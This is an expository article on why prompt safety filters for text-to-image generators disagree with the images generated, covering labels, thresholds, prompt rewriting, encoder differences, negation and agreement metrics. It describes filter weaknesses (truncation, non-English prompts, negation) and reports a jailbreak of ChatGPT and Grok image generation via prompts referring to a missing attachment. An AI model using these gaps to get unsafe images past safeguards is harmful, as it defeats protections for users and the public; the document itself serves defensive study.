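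The text encoder is another possible cause. The researchers retrained the generator with the encoder from CLIP and with the one from SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe meanings. On the cleaned data, the rate was 14.7% with CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP. On the original data, the rates were 18.5% and 13.0%, so unsafe training images raised the risk by three to four percentage points with these encoders too.

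The CLIP and SafeCLIP figures each come from a single training run, and it is unclear how much results vary by chance between runs. In one check, a second run on the cleaned data ended within 0.4 points of the first. In a larger set of repeats with T5-Gemma, the rates for cleaned data ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. The table reporting these repeats has the same five numbers in its first row and first column for both training sets, which looks like a copying error. The difference between CLIP and T5-Gemma could easily be due to chance. SafeCLIP's 9.6% is below all the repeats, so its advantage is probably real.

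In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remaining risk largely to the text encoder. They revised this after a later test, in which they computed the average difference between T5-Gemma's vectors for unsafe and safe prompts and removed that direction from the embedding before generating images. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, so this did not help. They now point instead to the image-generating network, which can combine things it learned from harmless pictures into a harmful one. This fits the training loss, since a generator that has learned otters and bowler hats separately can usually draw an otter in a bowler hat. However, the test rules out only a single direction in the embedding, and SafeCLIP's result shows that the encoder still matters.

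Cleaning the data hardly changed standard measures of image quality and of how well images matched their captions. But the benefit of cleaning partly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 attractive images, none of which any of the four judges had flagged. The rate for the cleaned model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic and so more likely to count as unsafe. Whatever the cause, an operator who fine-tunes a generator only to improve its style can change which prompts a filter should block.

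### Labels describe the text, but the harm is in the picture

The filter's labels leave out information. Many of them are also wrong about the picture, because the people or programs that assigned them judged only the text.

Some early studies used classifiers unrelated to images. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project to collect prompts that lead to harmful pictures, tested two on its prompts. The first, Google's Perspective API, was trained on millions of comments from sites such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, and scores text for qualities such as insult, profanity and threat. The second was trained on 19,604 Reddit posts. Their labels describe how a text may affect its reader, not what a generator would draw from it.

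Liu and colleagues also labelled text, although they created their training data specifically for image prompts. They had a language model write a sentence around each forbidden concept and then rewrite it without the concept, so that "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". They labelled the first sentence unsafe and the second safe. This produced 226,104 prompts across 723 concepts. The pairs are useful because a filter can't succeed by reacting to "a man", which occurs in both. But the labels depend on how the sentences were written, and no image generator was involved in assigning them.

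A text label predicts the picture well for gore but poorly for self-harm, which depends more on context. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) gave five open generators prompts that were written to be harmful and that text-moderation tools had confirmed as harmful. People then judged 1,500 of the images and found harmful content in 89.2% of cases for gore, 47.6% for sexual content, 46.0% for hate speech, 43.6% for stereotypes and 34.5% for self-harm. The figure for sexual content may be higher than it would be for ordinary models, because the five generators included versions that users had tuned to produce explicit images.

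Zhang and colleagues measured the same gap for five older collections of risky prompts. The share of generated images that were risky ranged from 32.0% for I2P to 55.1% for SafeSora, a collection made for video generators. They blame the gap on automatic labelling without human checks and on unclear wording.

The figure of 32.0% is an average over images, so it doesn't imply that 68% of the prompts in I2P have the wrong label. A prompt that gives a risky image one time in three is far above a tolerance of 0.05, so if every prompt had a risk of 0.32, every "unsafe" label would be right. If the prompts were split as unevenly as possible, with some at a risk of 1 and the rest at 0.05, only 28% of the labels would be right. The average is the same in both cases, but generating several images of each prompt could distinguish them.

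The accuracy of text labels also changes as generators improve. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced at least one bloody picture in two attempts for 67.6% of Zhang and colleagues' prompts in that category, and HiDream, a 2025 model, did so for 94.6%. For explicit pornography, the share fell from 97.6% to 78.1%. Newer models follow prompts more closely, which makes the text a better guide to the image, but developers also seem to suppress sexual images more than other kinds. The same filter, trained on text labels, would therefore raise fewer false alarms about blood and more about pornography with HiDream than with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

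*Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* emphasised that "safe" labels can be wrong too, and argued that such cases may be worse than deliberate misuse because the user never asked for the harmful picture. Friedrich and colleagues found that safe prompts rarely produced unsafe pictures. However, their safe prompts may not be typical of ordinary use, and a rate near the judge's noise level is hard to interpret in either direction.

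### Training a filter on what the generator drew

One remedy is to label each prompt according to the images it produces. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) labels a prompt unsafe (y = 1) if the image generated from it is unsafe. The *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) generates several images from each prompt, using different random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting noise), and labels each image with a vision-language model. Both projects trained detectors that use the generator's intermediate results, but a developer could train a prompt filter on the same labels.

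Cross-entropy suits this purpose well. Suppose the judge answers 0 or 1 and a prompt has risk u. Over many images, the filter's average loss on that prompt is

−u log q − (1 − u) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = u. A filter trained on enough pictures from one generator would therefore learn to output the prompt risk itself, at least for prompts like those in its training data. With text labels, the same loss teaches the filter to predict what an annotator would think of the wording.

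Some of the remaining error would come from the image judge. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three automatic judges with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's safety checker matched the human labels on 59.0% of them, a detector from the earlier *Unsafe Diffusion* study on 73.5%, and a commercial moderation service on 89.2%. Even the best judge could be too inaccurate for a tolerance of 0.05. If it misjudged 10.8% of images regardless of content, a prompt that never produced an unsafe image would appear to have a risk of 0.108, and the filter would learn to block it. Real errors probably cluster on borderline images, in which case the filter wouldn't learn to block plainly harmless prompts. A developer who knows the error rate can also correct for it.

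Chance is another source of error. Friedrich and colleagues took 256 of their test prompts and made 16 images of each with the generator trained on cleaned data. For 57% of the prompts, none of the 16 images was unsafe. For 2%, all were, and for the other 40%, whether an image was unsafe depended on the seed. If a prompt in that last group is labeled from a single image, the label depends partly on chance. Averaging over more images or over many similar prompts reduces the problem but requires generating and judging far more images.

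About 15.6% of all the images in this test were unsafe, which means the mixed prompts produced unsafe images roughly a third of the time. At a tolerance of 0.05, blocking most of these prompts is correct by definition. Even a perfect filter would therefore prevent about two harmless pictures for every unsafe one, because the prompt alone doesn't determine which picture the noise will lead to.

Outcome labels apply to only one version of one generator. After fine-tuning of the kind that raised the unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%, the developer would have to generate images from the training prompts and judge them again. Text labels don't become outdated in this way, which may be one reason developers still use them. The other is surely cost, since labelling a sentence doesn't require generating an image.

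### How costs set the threshold

Even with good labels, the filter's score is only an estimate, so the best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let π be the estimated probability that a prompt's risk exceeds the tolerance, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_fa the cost of a false alarm. Passing the prompt has an expected cost of π C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − π) C_fa. Blocking is cheaper when

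π > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the filter gives each of 100 prompts a 10% chance of being too risky. If the estimates are right, blocking them all causes 90 false alarms, and passing them all causes 10 misses, which are as bad as 200 false alarms. The operator should block them, knowing that nine out of ten of those decisions will be wrong. Prompts with a 4% chance fall just below the threshold, so the filter passes them and misses four in every 100. Some of the disagreement between filter and generator therefore comes from the operator's choice of threshold. An operator who treated both errors as equally bad would set it at 50% and accept many more misses.

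The relative weight given to missed unsafe prompts and blocked safe ones affects the filter's decisions only because it can't classify every prompt with certainty. If it could, π, its estimated probability that a prompt is unsafe, would always be 0 or 1, and any threshold between them would give the same decisions.

The same algebra applies if the operator weighs errors per image instead of per prompt. Blocking a prompt with risk u prevents a harmless image with probability 1 − u, and passing it produces an unsafe one with probability u. The break-even risk is again the harm of refusing a harmless image divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of producing an unsafe one. Lee and colleagues' default tolerance of 0.05 would therefore suit an operator who considers an unsafe image 19 times as bad as a refused harmless one.

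The rule works only if the scores are real probabilities, and some loss functions can prevent that. *SafeGuider* (2025) trains its filter with a form of cross-entropy that averages the loss over safe and unsafe prompts separately, then adds the two averages. This keeps the larger group from dominating the training, but it also produces scores as if half of all prompts were unsafe. If the true share is 1%, the odds implied by the scores are 99 times too high. A threshold of 4.8% on the real probability then corresponds to a score of about 0.83. An operator who set the score threshold to 0.048 instead would block prompts with as little as a one in 2,000 chance of being unsafe.

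## How their inputs and embeddings differ

Even a filter with good labels and a sensible threshold can misjudge a prompt if it works from different information than the generator. In some systems, the filter and generator receive different text. In others, they receive the same text, but their encoders turn it into vectors that keep different parts of its meaning.

### When the generator receives something else

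Many services place a language model between the user and the generator to translate requests or add visual detail. If the filter reads the prompt p before this step and the generator receives the rewritten text r(p), the prompt risk is

u(p) = E[u_G(r(p))]

Here u_G(r) is the risk of a text r when the generator receives it directly, and E averages over the rewriter's possible outputs. A filter could predict u_G(p) perfectly and still be wrong, because the generator receives the rewritten text instead of p.

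Pladet's master's thesis at TU Delft, *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation* (2024), examined prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3. At the time, the system translated Dutch prompts into English and then rewrote the prompts in both languages. Pladet wrote 500 short prompts about violence and 500 about sexual content, each in English and Dutch, and used Google's Perspective API, a classifier for online comments, to score the texts before and after rewriting.

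| Prompts | Median score before rewriting | Median score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, English | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Violence, Dutch | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Sexual content, English | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Sexual content, Dutch | 0.37 | 0.07 |

Rewriting lowered the scores in three of the four groups but raised them for Dutch violence prompts. Pladet suspects that the classifier works poorly on Dutch, so the scores may have risen mainly because translation made the violence easier to detect. Even so, a filter of this kind placed before the translation would give these prompts a median score of 0.04, while the same filter would give the text that reached the generator a score of 0.14.

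The scores rate the text of a prompt, and they did not closely match how violent the images were. The rewritten English violence prompts had a median score of only 0.10, yet Pladet graded 68.5% of the images that DALL·E 3 returned for such prompts as at least slightly violent. For Dutch prompts, the figure was 78.0%. DALL·E 3 also refused more of the Dutch prompts (67% against 45%), so a little over a third of all English requests and about a quarter of all Dutch ones produced a violent image.

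An operator can avoid the mismatch by running the filter on the rewritten text, or on both versions. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has checks at both stages. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the product reports that, in tests using requests designed to produce prohibited images, the prompt checks flagged the requests behind 77.2% of the prohibited images in the ordinary mode. In "thinking" mode, where a language model reasons about the request and may search the web before drawing, they flagged the requests behind only 47.8%.

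That drop has two possible explanations, which OpenAI's figures can't separate. The first is that the remaining violations were harder for any check to catch. This is probably true, because the thinking model is trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones, and only 6.7% of its images broke the policy, against 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The image layer's detection rate also fell, from 87.3% to 76.9%. The second is that the picture is harder to predict from the request once a model has added material of its own. That would fit with the prompt layer's rate falling 29 points and the image layer's only 10.

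**Truncation.** CLIP's text encoder accepts 77 tokens, including two that mark the start and end. That leaves room for perhaps 50 or 60 English words, and a generator that relies on CLIP alone, such as the first Stable Diffusion models, never receives the rest. Filters built on BERT-type encoders usually accept 512 tokens. If a long prompt mentions a wound in its ninetieth word, the filter may block it even though the generator never received that word. With newer generators, the filter may instead miss text that the generator receives, since a large language model used as a text encoder can accept far more text than a compact filter.

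The operator can reject prompts that exceed the filter's limit, or split them and block the prompt if any piece scores too high. Splitting makes false alarms more likely, because the filter can wrongly flag any of the pieces. If each harmless piece has a 1% chance of being flagged and the errors are independent, a harmless prompt split into ten pieces has a 9.6% chance of being blocked.

A safety filter may read only the latest message, while the image generator may have the whole conversation and any uploaded files. The filter then has to classify a prompt like "Make her coat blue instead" without the picture it refers to.

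A case of this kind made the news in June 2026. Mindgard, a British AI security firm, slightly altered an instruction that people were sharing for fun and found that the altered version made ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent images. The instruction looked innocent and did not specify what the picture should show, according to *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report republished by Capital FM. BBC journalists saw some of the images but did not publish the instruction's wording.

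According to The Indian Express, OpenAI said part of the problem was prompts that refer to an attached image when the user has attached none. The company said it was working on getting ChatGPT to ask for the missing file instead of generating a picture. It also added safeguards against this type of prompt, although Mindgard said small changes still produced worrying results. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the method also worked on SpaceXAI's Grok.

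If OpenAI is right, the same sentence can carry very different risks depending on whether an image is attached. It is a routine request when it comes with an ordinary photograph, but without an attachment the generator could produce a picture of almost anything. A filter that receives only the sentence must classify both cases the same way, however well it processes English, whereas a check for an attached file would distinguish them.

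The explanation shows why the picture was unconstrained, but not why it was so often violent. One of Mindgard's researchers suspects the training data is the cause. The explanation also doesn't show why the images got past the check that OpenAI says it runs on finished pictures. The reports don't give the share of attempts that produced prohibited images, so outsiders can't estimate u(p).

### The same text in different encoders

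When both components do receive the same text, the first difference between them is usually the tokenizer. A filter built on mBERT and a generator built on Qwen2.5-VL have separate vocabularies, so a rare word may be a single token for one and several fragments for the other. Common words are largely unaffected, but names, slang and misspellings are more likely to be misinterpreted because the encoder must infer their meaning from fragments that also occur in unrelated words. A single generator can also use two schemes, as HunyuanImage-2.1 does by combining a vision-language model that works on word fragments with ByT5, which works on single bytes and so preserves exact spelling.

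Encoders also differ in the languages they cover, which can change a prompt's risk. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has no translation step, and its CLIP encoder learned mostly from English captions. Pladet graded 36.6% of the model's images from English violence prompts as at least slightly violent, but only 10.0% of those from the Dutch versions. The comparison covers the same 500 prompts in both languages because the model's image checker blocked none of them. A filter that understood both languages equally well would block the same prompts in each and raise many more false alarms in Dutch. A filter that understood only English, in front of a generator that also understood Dutch, would instead miss Dutch prompts that produce violent images.

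A third difference is pooling. Most classifiers compress a text into one vector before scoring it, often by averaging the token vectors h₁, …, h_n:

h̄ = (1/n) Σₜ hₜ

The generator usually keeps all the token vectors, and cross-attention can weight them differently in each region of the picture. Suppose a description of a kitchen has 50 tokens. Forty-nine have the vector (1, 0), and one, for a bloodstain, has the vector (0, 1). Pooling them by averaging gives (0.98, 0.02), which has a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to (1, 0). The bloodstain barely changes the pooled vector, but cross-attention can still give its token nearly all the weight in a region of the picture.

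Real encoders are less extreme because each token's vector also carries information about its neighbours. A trained classifier can learn to react strongly to the second coordinate, but it then has to distinguish 0.02 from the small variations that harmless wording causes, which is harder than detecting a 1 in a single token.

Pooling also limits how far research on one kind of encoder applies to the other. *SpaceVLM* (2025) describes a way to remove a negated concept from a text's pooled CLIP vector. The method raised accuracy on 107 negated prompts by up to 37% over other methods. The test used GALIP, an older type of generator that takes a single vector, and the paper leaves diffusion models for later work.

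The last difference is size. The Mistral model in FLUX.2 has about 85 times as many parameters as mE5, one of the encoders that Wang and colleagues tested as a filter. A small encoder can recognise a topic but may lose finer distinctions. The test prompts in *InGuard* include descriptions of characters that only resemble protected ones, such as a round blue robot animal without ears, a lookalike of the cartoon character Doraemon. The five generators rarely drew a protected character from such prompts, and no category of harmless prompts, lookalikes included, led to flagged images more than 3.2% of the time. A filter that can't tell a lookalike from the original would therefore raise a false alarm on most of these prompts.

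### Three prompts in two spaces

These differences can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a filter blocks every prompt whose cosine similarity to a prohibited prompt *a* is at least 0.8. *Latent Guard* uses a rule of this form, and *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* applies one to a list of unsafe phrases, using embeddings from a sentence encoder.

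Let the filter's encoder and the generator's encoder place three prompts as follows:

| Prompt | Filter's vector | Cosine with a | Generator's vector | Cosine with a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| b | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 |
| c | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 |

All the vectors have length 1, so each cosine is the first coordinate. For b, the filter computes 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold, so it passes the prompt. But a and b are only 16 degrees apart in the generator's space, compared with 53 degrees in the filter's. If similar embeddings lead to similar pictures, b is about as risky as a, and the filter should have blocked it. The filter does block c, which may well be a false alarm, since c is 74 degrees from a in the generator's space.

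No threshold on the filter's cosine would block b and let c through, because the two encoders rank these prompts in opposite orders of closeness to a. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch b but still block c, and raising it above 0.8 to let c through would still let b pass.

A trained classifier has more freedom. If its training labels were based on what the generator draws, it could learn to block every prompt whose second coordinate in the filter's space is above −0.3, which catches a and b and passes c. A different arrangement of the prompts therefore causes errors in filters that rely on similarity and in trained filters that learned from the wrong labels, but it does not by itself force a trained filter to make mistakes. If the encoder gives two prompts the same vector and the generator draws them differently, no training of the final layer can separate them.

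The example also assumes that nearby embeddings lead to similar pictures. A generator can be sensitive to small changes in some directions, so a cosine similarity of 0.96 is a reason to expect similar risk but doesn't guarantee it.

### Word order and negation

An encoder that registered only which words occur in a prompt could not distinguish "white gloves and a red floor" from "red gloves and a white floor". In a picture of an operating theatre, the red floor might look covered in blood, while the red gloves might just look like gloves of that colour.

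In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP could match an image to the correct caption when the other choice had two parts swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Across more than 50,000 cases, CLIP chose the right caption 62% of the time when the swap involved attributes, 56% for spatial relations and 61% for verbs. Guessing would be right half the time. BLIP, another model of the period, reached 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs.

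"When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words" traces CLIP's weakness with word order to its training on matching captions with images. When the words of captions were shuffled in standard retrieval tests, most models still found the right image almost as often. Training on this task does little to teach word order if a model can match captions without it.

CLIP's text vectors may hold more information than comparing them with image vectors reveals. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* measures whether the two match correctly. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds the bag-of-words failure in this comparison but not within text or images alone. Stable Diffusion trains its own cross-attention on the text vectors instead of comparing them with image vectors, so it could learn to use information that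 cosine similarity misses.

Negation is even harder for CLIP-type models. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models could pick the correct description of an image from four options. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what the image included, and 3% of the time when it stated what the image did not include.

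The 3% score needs an explanation because guessing would give 25%. For a photograph of a dog, the correct answer might be "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong answers "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" matches the photograph better with the sentence about the dog, so it chooses the wrong answer almost every time. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias.

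CLIP models with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters did about equally badly, and neither SigLIP nor AIMV2, two later designs, beat the original CLIP. Training on millions of synthetic captions with negations did raise accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, by 28% according to the paper's abstract or 40% according to its introduction.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Not Just What's There* (2026) attributes the problem partly to scarcity, since negation occurs in at most 0.7% of training captions. People describe what a photograph shows and seldom list what is missing. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the way such models compare images with text is also at fault, because models trained on negated captions still do poorly. Some information about negation is still present, since *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, 2024) located parts of CLIP's text encoder that process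 it.

### Whether newer generators do better

Next-word prediction depends heavily on word order, so generators that use language models as encoders should have an advantage. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues speculated that Google's Imagen handled complex prompts better because it used T5, a language model. Two large tests from late 2026 show how much the newer encoders have improved at handling negation.

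Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, paired each negated prompt, such as "a desk without a lamp", with a positive one. Three vision models estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 how clearly the lamp appeared in each image, and the researchers took the median. Their index is the difference:

NSI = R⁺ − R⁻

R⁺ is the score for the image generated from the positive prompt, and R⁻ is the score for the image generated from the negated one. A generator that always drew the lamp for the positive prompt and never for the negated one would score close to 1.

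FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all scored below 0.038 on about 152,000 pairs. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09 on smaller samples. The scale makes the results look slightly worse than they are, since objects averaged only about 0.64 even when the prompt asked for them, but a change of less than 0.04 is very small. The generators usually failed by drawing the object whether or not the prompt asked for it, or by making it only somewhat less prominent when told to leave it out. They almost never drew an object only when told to leave it out.

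FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 use large vision-language models as text encoders, so replacing CLIP has not been enough to solve the problem with negation. The better results from OpenAI and Google may come partly from prompt rewriting, because a language model can turn "a desk without a lamp" into a description that doesn't mention a lamp. Neither company publishes enough to check this, and OpenAI has released newer image models since those results.

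*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with a different method. It tested eleven generators on 4,800 prompts and required every named object to appear, so a generator couldn't satisfy "a non-red cup" by leaving out the cup. Nine of the eleven did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3% for colours, but only from 45.8% to 43.2% for statements about whether objects were near each other. In 41.5% of all failures, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

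Replacing the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, raised accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%. This suggests that an encoder can represent a negation without the image network using it. The network was trained with the old encoder's vectors, on captions that rarely contained negations. However, the test is hard for the new encoder, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed most of the prompts with its original encoder too.

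The failure seen in these prompts about lamps and cups also matters for safety. Suppose someone asks for an operating theatre with no blood. A large language model used as a filter correctly interprets the request and passes it. If the generator draws blood anyway, the filter has missed an unsafe image because it interpreted the prompt correctly. A blocklist containing "blood" would correctly block the prompt, but only by accident, since it matches the word and ignores the "no" before it.

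Zhao and colleagues assembled 452 prompts to test such cases, including ones that mention something risky only to say that it is forbidden. Without any filter, 9.5% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were unsafe, as were 9.0% of those from the much newer version 3.5. PixArt-α had the lowest rate, 6.2%, but it also produced the safest images on their other prompt sets, so its handling of prohibitions may not be the reason. About 39% of the prompts did not have this kind of ambiguity, and the averages don't show which prompts led to the unsafe images.

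Image judges also have trouble with negation. Elfatairy and colleagues asked eight vision-language models both affirmative and negated questions about the same pictures, such as whether a bench was wooden and whether it was non-wooden. All eight agreed less with human annotators on the negated questions. An operator who asks a judge to confirm that an image contains no blood may get a less reliable answer than one who asks whether it contains any.

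### Comparing two embedding spaces

A developer may want to measure how much a filter's encoder and a generator's encoder differ before combining them. Comparing their vectors directly is useless because one encoder may produce vectors with 768 entries and the other with 4,096, and even if the lengths match, the third entry of one has no connection with the third entry of the other. Rotating all the vectors of one encoder would change their entries but not the cosine similarity between any two of them. Developers therefore usually feed the same texts to both encoders, measure how the vectors relate to one another within each space, and compare the results. If an encoder produces one vector per token, the developer must first pool them into a single vector for each text, which discards some of the information the generator uses.

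**Nearest-neighbour overlap.** For each text i, find the k texts closest to it in the filter's space, N_F(i), and the k closest in the generator's space, N_G(i). The overlap is the average share that the two sets have in common:

m = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_F(i) ∩ N_G(i)| / k

It is 1 if every text has the same neighbours in both spaces. Unrelated encoders would score about k/(n − 1) by chance.

Take the three prompts above with k = 1. The nearest neighbour of a is c in the filter and b in the generator. The nearest neighbour of b is a in both. The nearest neighbour of c is a in the filter and b in the generator. The neighbours match for one of the three prompts, so m = 1/3. With so few prompts, chance alone would give 1/2 on average.

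**Centred kernel alignment**, or CKA, uses the strength of every relation instead of only the closest ones. In its simplest form, it takes three steps:

1. In each space, subtract the average vector from every text's vector.
2. Compute the dot product of every pair of texts. This gives one n × n table for the filter, K, and one for the generator, L.
3. Treat the two tables as long lists of numbers and take the cosine between them.

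CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Rotating a space or scaling it uniformly does not change the result, which lies between 0 and 1. For the three prompts, the result is about 0.48.

For a filter, nearest-neighbour overlap is usually more informative than CKA. CKA gives most weight to the largest differences between texts, such as those between recipes and battle scenes. Two encoders can represent these differences similarly and get a high score, yet differ in how close they place a negated prompt to the same prompt without the negation. Nearest-neighbour overlap is more sensitive to fine distinctions, but only if the test includes prompts that differ in such ways. Testing on ordinary holiday captions would reveal little about prompts close to the limits of a policy, whichever measure is used.

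### Do encoders become more alike as they grow?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes represent the world in increasingly similar ways. It compares many models by nearest-neighbour overlap, which measures how often two models place the same items close together. Vision models that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than weaker ones did. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely in which captioned pictures they represented as similar.

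"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" mainly argues that few representations are good for many tasks at once. The more tasks a model has to handle, the fewer representations suit them all, and a larger model is more likely to find one that does. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. Since text and images both come from the same world, models of either kind should end up representing that world in similar ways.

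If this is right, the mismatch between the two embedding spaces in the example should shrink as operators replace small classifiers with large language models and developers replace text encoders with them too. Prompts that are close together in the generator's space would increasingly be close together in the filter's space.

One reason for doubt is that the highest overlap Huh and colleagues measured between language and vision models was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remainder is noise or a real difference. Two text encoders should agree more than that, since they read the same input. But the argument that training on many tasks pushes models toward similar representations applies to large general-purpose models, not to a compact filter trained for a single task.

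The choice of measure can also make encoders appear to converge. When vectors have far more entries than there are texts in the test, even random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. The two similarity tables that CKA compares then look almost the same, and the score approaches 1 even if the encoders have nothing in common. Larger models tend to have longer vectors, so their CKA scores can rise for this reason alone. Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids this problem because unrelated encoders score k/(n − 1) by chance, regardless of vector length.

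Models can also converge on a mistake. In tests by Alhamoud and colleagues, larger CLIP models were no better at negation than smaller ones, and two encoders that both treat "no dog" like "a dog" would agree with each other. A shared mistake can help a filter match a generator. If the generator draws blood even when the prompt includes "no blood", a filter that also overlooks the "no" will be right more often than one that handles the negation correctly. But the next generator may handle negation properly, and the same blocks would then be false alarms.

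Convergence between their embeddings would not help when the filter and the generator receive different text, or when the filter has no information about whether the user attached a file. It would also not account for the effect of the image network. The seven generators in *No Safe Dose* shared a text encoder, so both measures of similarity would be exactly 1, yet their rates of unsafe images differed clearly.

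## How disagreement is measured

To measure how often a filter and a generator agree, a tester has to run the generator, judge the images it produces and compare those judgments with the filter's decisions. Similar embeddings make agreement more likely but don't show how often it happens.

### The procedure

The test takes five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, and settle the policy and the tolerance τ in advance.
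2. Run the filter on every prompt and record whether it passes or blocks it, without acting on the decision.
3. Generate several images from every prompt, including the blocked ones, with different random seeds.
4. Let the image judge score every image without access to the filter's decision.
5. Average the scores for each prompt, mark the prompt as unsafe if the average exceeds τ, and count the four combinations of decision and outcome.

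The result is a cross-tabulation, a table with the filter's decisions in the rows and the outcomes in the columns. If a service rewrites prompts, the tester should give the filter and the generator the versions each would receive in normal use.

The accuracy of the fifth step depends on the number of images per prompt. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a judge that answers only 0 or 1, one unsafe image out of five gives an average of 0.2, so the tester marks the prompt as unsafe. As a result, the tester wrongly marks 9.6% of prompts with a true risk of 0.02 as unsafe. Of the prompts with a true risk of 0.2, 32.8% produce five harmless images, and the tester wrongly marks them as safe. With 20 images, the average exceeds the tolerance only if at least two are unsafe, and the error rates fall to about 6% and 7%, respectively.

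Making so many images takes a long time. *InGuard* gives times of about 5 to 28 seconds per image on one graphics processor, depending on the generator. Twenty images for each of its 10,000 test prompts would take that processor between 11 and 65 days, which may be why Wang and colleagues made only one per prompt. Over thousands of prompts, single images still give a fair estimate of how often users would receive an unsafe picture. However, using one seed throughout means that any peculiarity of that starting noise could affect many prompts.

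### What the logs of a live system leave out

An operator can use the logs of real prompts it already has, but they show disagreement only on prompts that the filter passed. For those prompts, the log can include the image, so the operator can count the harmful images that the filter missed. A blocked prompt leaves no image, so the operator can't tell whether the generator would have drawn anything harmful. Lenders have the same problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

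An operator also cannot calculate the miss rate, which is the share of all unsafe prompts that the filter passes, because an unknown number of unsafe prompts are among the blocked ones. An operator who finds 20 misses among 860 passed prompts knows only that 2.3% of the passed prompts were unsafe. The miss rate would be 20% if the filter also blocked 80 unsafe prompts, but 100% if it blocked none.

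Complaints are a poor measure of how often a filter blocks harmless prompts, because many people reword a blocked prompt or give up. Operators can get a better estimate by taking a random sample of blocked prompts, generating images from them in a closed test system and showing the images only to the image judge. If 200 of 500 sampled prompts are harmless, about 40% of all blocks are false alarms, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Operators can't do this where the images would be illegal to make, as with sexual images of children.

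Missing images can also distort other tests. Lee and colleagues compared safeguards on 3,000 captions of ordinary photographs. Latent Guard blocked 13.5% of the captions, and another filter, GuardT2I, blocked 32.9%. They measured image quality with a score that compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real photographs. The filters removed part of the set, so the score got worse even though the remaining images could be as good as before.

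### A worked example

Suppose a tester puts 1,000 prompts through the procedure, and 100 turn out to be unsafe. The filter blocked 80 of those and 60 of the 900 harmless ones.

| | Unsafe | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Filter passes | 20 | 840 | 860 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three figures follow directly:

- Miss rate: 20/100 = 20%
- False-alarm rate: 60/900 ≈ 6.7%
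- Raw agreement: (80 + 840)/1,000 = 92%

The raw agreement sounds impressive, but a filter that passed every prompt would reach 90%, because 90% of the prompts are harmless. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing two sets of verdicts, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if the filter blocked the same number of prompts at random. The filter blocks 14% of the prompts and 10% are unsafe, so

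p_e = 0.14 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.788

κ = (0.92 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) ≈ 0.62

Blocking 140 prompts at random would give 78.8% agreement. The filter closes 62% of the gap between that and perfect agreement, which is a kappa of 0.62. Kappa is 0 for a filter that does only as well as chance, including one that passes everything, and negative for one that does worse.

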